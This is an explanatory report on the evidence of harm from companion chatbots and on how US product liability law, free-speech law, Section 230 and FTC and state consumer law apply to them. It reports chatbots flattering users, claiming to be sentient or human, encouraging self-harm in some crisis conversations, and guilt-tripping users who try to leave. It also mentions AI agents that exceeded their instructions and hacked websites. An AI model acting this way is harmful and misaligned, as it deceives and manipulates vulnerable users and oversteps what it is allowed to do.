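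Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and in about a fifth they claimed or implied that they were sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

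The logs provide the strongest evidence on how the chatbot behaved. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in just over half of them, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about one in ten. Encouraging or facilitating self-harm was a failure even if the user would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

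The logs lack a comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had none from people who talked to GPT-4o just as much and stayed well. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content, but the logs included too few conversations with it to tell whether it was better than GPT-4o.

Accounts of addiction have a similar limit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use, written up to April 2025. Some people were hooked on role-play, some on a companion, and some on asking question after question. They described relapses and conflicts with the rest of their lives, much as people with other behavioural addictions do. Because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", the posts can't show how many users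 are affected, and nobody examined the people who wrote them.

These accounts suggest that one remedy won't suit everyone. Someone who stays up writing stories with invented characters may be able to switch to another hobby, but a hobby wouldn't replace a companion that feels like a partner.

### Simulated users

Simulations can test how chatbots respond without the results depending on who chooses to use them. Researchers can present the same invented patient to every chatbot, so any difference in the replies comes from the chatbots or from chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one such study, which simulated more than 157,000 turns of conversation based on documented cases of harm and found systematic safety failures related to depression, addiction and suicide.

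Such tests can't measure how the replies affect real people. A trial with 6,474 people, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, provides some evidence. After a single twenty-minute conversation, up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships. Some would presumably have done the same without it. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that bad chatbot advice is harmless because people ignore it.

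### The study that would settle it

Giving vulnerable people a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them would be unethical. Instead, a company could randomly assign some of its users to the ordinary product and others to a version that flatters less, doesn't claim to have feelings and lets people leave. With the users' consent, independent researchers would link both groups' data to hospital records and follow them for at least a year.

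The study would have to be very large. If 5 in 10,000 people using the gentler version were hospitalized with psychosis or mania in a year, and 6 in 10,000 using the ordinary one, the researchers would need about 860,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could recruit that many, but the two groups together would be only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

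*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds up over days or weeks, through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. Hospital admissions would come late in that process, so the researchers should also question a smaller sample every week to help show whether heavy use comes before or after the distress.

A third group without a chatbot would show whether even the gentler version does harm or good. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is a small precedent, in which participants either talked to Replika or played games for three weeks. Many people would refuse to give up a chatbot for a year, so the third group would probably have to be smaller and its test shorter.

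The comparison between the two versions matters most for regulation, because companies can change a chatbot's design more easily than they can change who uses it. If the gentler version led to fewer admissions, the ordinary version must have caused some admissions, however troubled its users already were.

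## Why do regulators treat a chatbot as a product?

Much of the case for treating chatbots as products is that the company can usually prevent an injury more easily than the person who suffers it. When OpenAI realised that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT too flattering, it restored the old version for everyone in about a day, which no user could have done.

Under US law, the maker of a defective product may have to pay for an injury even if it took reasonable care, whereas people who sue over a service or a book normally have to prove fault, and often lose. Chatbot companies therefore resist having their chatbots classed as products, and US courts have only partly accepted that classification.

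### Who can prevent the injury

A company decides how human its chatbot seems. Character.AI marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", according to *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group critical of the company.

Companies can also foresee some of the injuries. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that large technology companies plainly know about their chatbots' problems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it produced Nazi propaganda, and Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots before launch. After release, companies can measure what happens using conversations that outsiders cannot see, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users show signs of crisis each week.

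Buyers know much less. A parent who installs an app can't read its hidden instructions or look up how often it has gone wrong. The standard reason for strict product liability, as Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, explains, is that car buyers can't inspect every component either. The law puts the cost of a sticking accelerator on the manufacturer because it is better placed to find the fault, prevent it and insure against it. (Tone writes for FIRE, a US free-speech group, and thinks this reasoning fails for chatbots.)

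A chatbot is easier to repair than a car because the company can change the model on its own servers and the next reply will come from the new version, while a carmaker has to persuade owners to visit a garage.

The alternative is to tell each user to be careful. That works for a ladder, which doesn't make its user less cautious, but it works badly for a product whose design affects the user's judgement. A label telling Martin that chatbots can flatter people would have had to outweigh the chatbot's agreement with him at one in the morning. Krook points to growing evidence that labels identifying a chatbot as AI can even deepen users' trust.

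A warning may still work if it goes to someone other than the user. A parent who learns that a companion app can draw a child into a romance can act on the information, because the parent hasn't spent months in that romance.

### Cars and medicines

A chatbot's replies vary from one conversation to the next, so an inspector can learn less from testing one conversation than from testing the brakes on one car, which are the same on every car of that model.

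This makes testing harder, but not impossible. Medicines also affect people differently, so regulators measure how often each side effect occurs. They could test chatbots the same way. De Freitas and colleagues took a similar approach when they said goodbye to each companion app 200 times, which showed differences between the apps that a single reply could not have shown.

One terrible reply proves little about a chatbot's design. A chatbot that fails in one conversation in 100,000 will fail about ten times a day if it holds a million conversations a day. Whether that makes it defective depends partly on whether the company could have reduced the rate, and on what other users would have lost as a result. Regulators also can't weigh a general-purpose assistant's risks against an approved use, as they can with a medicine, because it has no particular use.

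The larger difference is that a chatbot usually does harm by changing what someone believes or does, whereas failed brakes can injure a driver whatever the driver believes. US courts have long been reluctant to blame a speaker for harm that results from the listener's own decisions. Tone cites *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 case in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can ignore a taunt.

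Many of the people this debate concerns, such as a 13-year-old or someone in a manic episode, do not meet the court's condition. The comparison with a car is therefore poor for a healthy adult who asks for facts and acts on them, but much better for a child who has become attached to a companion chatbot.

### Chatbots in toys

A stuffed panda with a chatbot inside is still a product. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with "unreasonable risks" of injury from consumer goods. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the agency's main tools, including coordinating recalls, examining products that people complain about and developing safety standards, some of them mandatory.

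A toy panda told the US PIRG Education Fund's testers where to find knives. If the panda's eye came loose and a child could choke on it, the maker would have no free-speech defence. The knife case is harder because the toy is a product but the danger lies in its words.

In the same 2026 tests, safety filters weakened during long conversations, which looks more like an ordinary mechanical fault. An engineer can reproduce the failure, measure how long it takes to appear and fix it, perhaps by ending the session sooner, without anyone deciding which ideas a toy may express. Common Sense Media's complaint about features that encourage a child to bond with a toy falls somewhere between a mechanical fault and a dispute over ideas.

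Toys also complicate the argument about control, because the toymaker often rents the model from another company. Recalling one toy panda would leave the same model running in other toys. The supplier could cut them all off, but only if it knew about them. Some toymakers have claimed to use Google's models even though Google bans their use in children's products.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

The first major test of these ideas in a US court was a lawsuit over Character.AI, a companion app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

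The following details are her allegations, as recounted in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted to the app. He left the school basketball team, spent more time alone in his room and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. In his journal he wrote that he couldn't go a single day without the Daenerys character. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

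His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible, and he died soon afterwards.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) blamed choices Character.AI had made, including "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The company responded to her lawsuit by pointing to its safety features, including suicide-prevention resources it had announced the day she sued. It said, "We care deeply about the safety of our users" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

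Google's part in the case goes back to 2021, when the founders worked there on a chatbot model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The founders left and started Character Technologies, which later used Google's cloud services. In August 2024 Google agreed to license the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders. Google told Payne that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

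### The app and its ideas

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a US judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google. She held that the defendants, by releasing the app, "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control.

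Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service. Conway accepted that courts do not usually count ideas, images or words as products, but she separated these from the software that delivers them. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a man injured by a driver for the taxi app Lyft said that the app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because his complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea in it.

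Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of claim. Some concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Others alleged that the app failed to confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

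Commentators disagree about this line. Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* defends chatbot output as protected expression but calls the judge's analysis of the product claims correct. Law professor Eric Goldman disagrees in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks product liability is meant for physical goods, that designing an app is expression, and that the line is "illusory" because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it does.

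Goldman is right about some features. A rough test is whether the company could fix the problem without changing what a character may say. It could add an age check or a reporting button this way, but stopping characters from insisting that they are real people, or from saying "Uhm" to sound nervous, would mean changing their words. This second group includes the features most likely to create attachment. The evidence on companion chatbots is most worrying for these features, and the order is least clear about them.

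Goldman also argued that the US Constitution bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app could hardly be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, barred the whole case. They claimed that users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, not that the chatbot itself had rights.

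Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But she wanted the defendants to show that the output was speech, and thought they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech, without explaining which similarities mattered.

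Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves it to an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made an expressive choice. Character.AI's output seemed closer to that situation, so Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open and could have ruled that it was speech after seeing the evidence.

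The critics are more persuasive on this point. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) points out that Barrett was writing about editors' choices over other people's posts, whereas this case concerned new text and the rights of its readers. If the right belongs to the reader, it is odd to look for human intention behind the words. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI chatbots protected by the First Amendment?* reports that a Georgia state court had suggested AI output could count as expressive speech.

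But calling the output speech would not end every lawsuit, because speech can still be fraud or defamation. In July 2026, Google was ordered to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

No higher court resolved the question in Garcia's case. Defendants can't normally appeal this kind of ruling until a case ends, so Character Technologies asked for special permission to appeal early, a request that FIRE supported and describes on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties then settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 covered the company, its founders and Google, and that they also settled four other cases. The court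 dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury heard the evidence, so nobody has established that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

The same dispute continues in a Florida suit over a mass shooting, in which a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

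### Mushrooms, games and songs

Tone's case against liability begins with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In 1988, two people picked and ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia wrongly described as safe. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that a book's paper and binding may be a product but its ideas are not, and that the publisher had no duty to check those ideas.

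Courts have treated other media the same way. A mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, saying he could no longer tell fantasy from reality, a claim close to Garcia's. She lost, as did a family that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song. Another family sued Netflix over a series depicting a teenager's suicide, and tried to avoid these precedents by blaming the algorithm that recommended it. The court rejected this argument because "Without the content, there would be no claim."

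These rulings rest on the belief that people can weigh an idea before acting on it, whereas they can't assess a hidden fault in a car. Authors also can't foresee everything that readers will do. The courts feared, too, that liability would frighten publishers away from useful subjects. Since *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* in 1964, the Supreme Court has treated damages for speech as a government restriction, because the fear of ruinous damages can silence people as effectively as a ban.

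Tone argues that this chilling effect could be worse for AI. A newspaper's editors can read every sentence before printing it, but a chatbot company can't check every reply, so it would have to block whole subjects. People might lose help identifying a cavity or choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom.

Liability could give a company a strong incentive to stop answering questions about medicines. Suppose it earns one cent per answer and gives ten million answers, making $100,000. A single $5 million judgment would cost it 50 times that. The company would be better off not answering, even if its answers had spared thousands of people a dangerous mistake, because it earns nothing from preventing those mistakes. People who can't afford a doctor would lose the most if it stopped.

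This argument is a good one for general information. It also applies to conversations about suicide, where a company worried about lawsuits might end the chat at the first mention of the subject. Some people tell nobody else, so they would lose the only place they talk about it.

The argument is weaker for companion apps. The mushroom book had the same text for every reader, and its publisher gained nothing if someone stayed up all night reading it. A companion app replies to one person and may draw on what that person said last month, and its company can earn more if they keep talking. Whether people can weigh what they read is also partly a question of psychology, and experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they can. A rule against messages that beg users to stay would not prevent anyone from getting advice about cleaning chemicals.

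Tone accepts that some claims may succeed. Courts have allowed suits over a detailed manual for contract killers and a "gun for hire" advertisement, and a chatbot that coaches someone through a specific crime might be comparable. Tone would apply ordinary injury law when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, because the harm comes from what the system did, not what it wrote. That distinction is harder to draw for a companion chatbot that spends months cultivating a teenager's affection.

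### Section 230

US websites also have a defence that newspapers lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta.

The Section 230 defence applies only when somebody else supplied the words. In a chat, the user asks a question and the company's model writes the answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a member of Congress, agrees that it does not cover content a company helps to create, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.

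Companies could argue that a model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail when the false statement originated with the chatbot. The defence might be stronger where a user wrote the instructions for a character, as many Character.AI users do. But Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

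Character.AI did not use Section 230 in its defence against Garcia, which an expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) took as a sign that companies doubt it would work. The two defences are also in some tension, because a company that claims the chatbot's words as its own speech makes itself the "information content provider" and gives up Section 230. Goldman notes that a company can avoid saying who the speaker is by relying on users' right to receive speech.

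Two rulings from March 2026 show where Section 230 protection may end. Both concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the advertisements, and the court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the investors focused on how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the court accepted the Section 230 defence.

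Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the finding that AI-made content could be Meta's own creation "unprecedented". However, it is a weak precedent. The court later dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law took precedence, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), and the case concerned advertisements rather than conversations. A German court in Munich went further and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI search summaries, treating them as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*.

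Social media cases may help chatbot users too. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not block the state's claims about Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* also describes a California jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube a month earlier over allegedly addictive features. If Section 230 doesn't protect such features on a site that hosts other people's posts, a chatbot company will find it harder to claim protection for its own features.

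In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* objects that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early. A company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to pay for a longer lawsuit before it wins.

Congress could settle whether AI counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill could not settle the First Amendment question, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

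## When does a chatbot company break US consumer protection law?

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, can act against a chatbot company without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product, because the federal law it enforces forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whether a company sells goods or services. The agency can also act before an injured customer sues, so it could stop a harmful practice early. The states have similar laws, and their attorneys general have been quicker than the FTC to use them against chatbot companies.

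### When is a practice unfair?

In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices against whatever it thought violated public policy. Its best-known plan, in 1978, was to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the Washington Post complained that the plan would make the FTC "a great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

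The FTC set out a narrower test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote it into law in 1994. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money, though a serious risk to health or safety can also count. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count, but according to a footnote it might in extreme cases where the FTC can clearly demonstrate a tangible injury. The footnote compares these cases with the harassing late-night phone calls that debt collectors are banned from making. A small harm to many people can also be substantial.

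The FTC also considers whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. It normally expects people to protect themselves by choosing a better seller, and intervenes when a company interferes with that choice. For example, one firm's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers paid for repairs or parts. Other companies sold fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, which the letter describes as "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers". The FTC says it applies the idea of undue influence only to practices that are close to coercion and cause significant injury.

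When it weighs the benefits, the agency also counts the cost of its own remedy, including paperwork and lost innovation.

### A goodbye answered with guilt

Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", as the chatbot did in one version of De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment.

The FTC would probably find it easiest to show that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Some users may like to feel missed when they leave, but the company could offer that as a setting, and writing a friendlier goodbye would cost it almost nothing.

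Whether users can avoid the harm is more open to dispute. The company would say that anyone can close the app without saying goodbye, and that users know what to expect after the first few times. The FTC could cite a case about the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. An app can't physically stop users from leaving, so the comparison is weak for a contented adult who downloaded it yesterday. It is stronger for a 13-year-old, or for someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year, because the message exploits an attachment that the app helped to create.

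Substantial injury is the hardest element to prove. In the experiment, this message kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. For someone who says goodbye once a day, that adds up to about 2.6 hours a year, which is annoying but not obviously an injury. Under the 1980 letter, emotional effects such as guilt and sadness mostly don't count as substantial injury.

The FTC would do better to look for lost money or damage to health. If the message led 1% of a million users to buy one unwanted $10 subscription, those 10,000 people would lose $100,000 in total. Lost sleep might count as a health risk, especially for people prone to mania. But the farewell experiment did not measure spending, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional health. To win, the FTC might need the company's records of spending and night-time use.

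### When is a company deceptive?

Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC doesn't have to show separately that anyone suffered an injury. The FTC (1983) listed three elements of deception in a policy statement.

The first is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency does not have to find anyone who believed the claim. It considers the overall impression, so an accurate disclosure in small print may not correct a misleading headline.

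Under the second element, the claim must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Calling a pastry made in America "Danish" is not deceptive just because "a few misguided souls" think it comes from Denmark. But if a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An exaggerated claim that most adults would not take seriously can be deceptive in an advertisement aimed at children.

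Third, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. If people would probably have chosen differently without the deception, the agency treats injury as likely.

The rule about groups helps vulnerable people most when a company targets them. If an app marketed to lonely teenagers has a character that insists it is human, the FTC can judge the claim by what a reasonable lonely teenager would believe. The case of Thongbue Wongbandue, the 76-year-old who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot, is harder. Nothing suggests that Meta aimed the character at people with impaired memories, so the FTC would probably start by asking what an ordinary adult would believe, and an ordinary adult might well notice the disclaimer. The FTC could still argue that "I'm REAL" would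 mislead ordinary adults too, and that a routine disclaimer doesn't correct such a direct claim. The rule helps someone like Martin, the electrician whose wife had left him, even less, because he belongs to no group that a company could be said to target.

Companies may also defend a claim as puffery, an exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. Character.AI's slogan "AI that feels alive" might qualify. But the FTC once rejected this defence when a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other grossly exaggerated claims made customers more likely to take the phrase seriously.

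### The FTC's study of seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The orders left out smaller companion apps such as Replika and PolyBuzz. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so the companies had to reply but were not accused of anything.

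Much of the information the FTC demanded is evidence it would need for the unfairness case above. The *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond and covered the period from January 2022. It required monthly revenue by age group, plans for making chats longer or more frequent, and any link the company had drawn between engagement and income. Companies also had to hand over research on harm, including experiments comparing versions of a product, and explain why they had rejected particular safeguards.

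The order required companies to report the median time people spent chatting, along with the 75th and 95th percentiles, the last of which would show how long the heaviest users chatted. Companies also had to produce complaints from users and concerns raised by their own staff. Melissa Holyoak, then one of the three commissioners, had been troubled by reports that employees had warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI 'friendship' chatbots for risks to kids*.

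The FTC's order included statements "made or delivered through" a company's chatbot among the representations the company had to disclose. This suggests that the agency thinks a chatbot's own words, like advertisements and help pages, could be deceptive claims by the company, though no court has to agree.

The study is less useful for understanding older users. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* names children and the elderly as vulnerable groups, but the order puts everyone aged 25 or over into a single age band, so the study's figures can't show whether people in their seventies use chatbots differently from people in their twenties.

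In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described the report as evidence for lawmakers who were relying on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, add that the study will also inform the agency's enforcement, though Ferguson signalled a cautious approach at first. The FTC does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders. The report may not name the worst performer, because the FTC has said it will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

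### A wider investigation, and few orders

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about potential consumer protection violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

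Unlike the study, this investigation could lead to charges, but it may have little to do with emotional manipulation. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links it to incidents in which the companies' AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites.

The FTC does not appear to have issued any order over a companion chatbot's treatment of vulnerable users. Its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising. It acted against DoNotPay for promoting a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one, and against Workado for overstating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. It also accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about how much they would earn, and the company agreed to an $18 million judgment. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford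 the rest.

The FTC has been more reluctant to pursue companies over what their products can do. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* finds no new cases of that kind and notes that the FTC, unusually, set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused of generating detailed product reviews with invented facts. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes a similar move away from ambitious unfairness cases. In that case, the dating service OkCupid had allegedly broken its privacy promises by sharing users' data with an AI company.

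An unfairness case about guilt at goodbye would run against this trend. A case about a broken promise would fit it well.

The FTC has also proposed a broader idea of deception that could in principle apply to flattery. In its July 2026 draft policy, it says AI companies market their products as giving the best answer they can, so steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can be deceptive (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026). A company that knowingly trained its chatbot to agree with people who were wrong would seem to fit that description.

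The FTC's announcement instead criticises state laws such as Colorado's, which the agency thinks may force companies to alter their models' answers for ideological reasons. In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller objects to the proposal on First Amendment grounds. He argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the Supreme Court protects, and that the draft doesn't identify one deceived consumer. A company sued over its chatbot's flattery could make the same constitutional argument. That would be harder if the company had advertised the chatbot as objective, because the case would then be about an ordinary advertising claim.

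### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can be less cautious than the FTC. EPIC, a US privacy group, and three former federal officials argue in a guide that laws on unfair and deceptive practices already cover chatbots, so states need not wait for new ones. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, and in June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same lawyers. But each state filed in its own courts, so nine state courts, including Florida's, may consider much the same claims and rule differently.

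The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summed up the case as "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans". The alleged lying is probably easier to prove than the alleged harm to children.

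Arizona's suit shows how a promise of safety can become a deception claim. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Proof of this alone would show a troubling product, but an unfairness claim would still require proof of substantial injury.

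The states therefore compare such behaviour with OpenAI's public statements. They say the company misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and they object to the 12+ and 13+ ratings it claimed for its app. Under the FTC's test, which state laws often resemble, the age rating is a claim to parents. It would be misleading if a reasonable parent took it to mean that the app was suitable for a 13-year-old and OpenAI had reason to know otherwise. It would be material because parents consider safety when choosing what a child may use. Arizona would not have to prove that ChatGPT had made any particular child ill.

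(Strictly, the FTC's test doesn't even require the company to have known that a claim was false. Evidence of knowledge still helps, and the complaints cite warnings from several whistleblowers.)

Other parts of the case look weaker. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Even if it did, a court might not find the pledge material, because few parents would have chosen a chatbot on that basis.

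Bernard and Hendrix describe how the states also use design as evidence in their complaints, citing sycophancy and imitated emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI described the flattery as a mistake, which could help the company on intent. But it also admitted that nobody had tested for sycophancy before the release, which could hurt it on testing.

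OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them, and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers, designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. It also says nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity.

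All the incidents in the complaints may date from before the release of the teenage version. If that version works, the states would have less reason to seek changes to the product, but OpenAI's earlier promises could still have been deceptive when it made them. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The nine-in-ten figure is not a defense to the main charge, because the states are mostly concerned with the other one in ten.

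### The settlement with Meta

This strategy had recently worked for the states. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

Bernard and Hendrix see the same approach in the OpenAI suits. The states again accuse a company of calling a product safe for children while designing it to hold their attention and collecting their data. A state can combine these claims in one case, so it can put pressure on the company without proving that the product is addictive. It can also ask for changes to the product, which may help current users more than a fine.

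Chatbots differ from social media in ways that help both the states and OpenAI. OpenAI can't blame other users for what ChatGPT writes, as Meta can for many posts. But Meta's business depends on people spending time looking at advertisements, while a teenager who asks ChatGPT one chemistry question and leaves may still be a good customer for OpenAI. So the states would need evidence that OpenAI gained from longer or more dependent use.

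A settlement also does not bind other companies or establish which designs are illegal. Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Industry-wide rules could protect more people, but OpenAI's proposal also shifts attention away from whether its own promises were true.

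### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A recent dispute over a promise to chatbot users began when Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company planned to sell its assets, including people's conversations with its characters, under the court's supervision.

The states say the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or physicians. The records also contained IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

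*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the sale, citing a privacy policy that had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old policy or honour requests to delete data.

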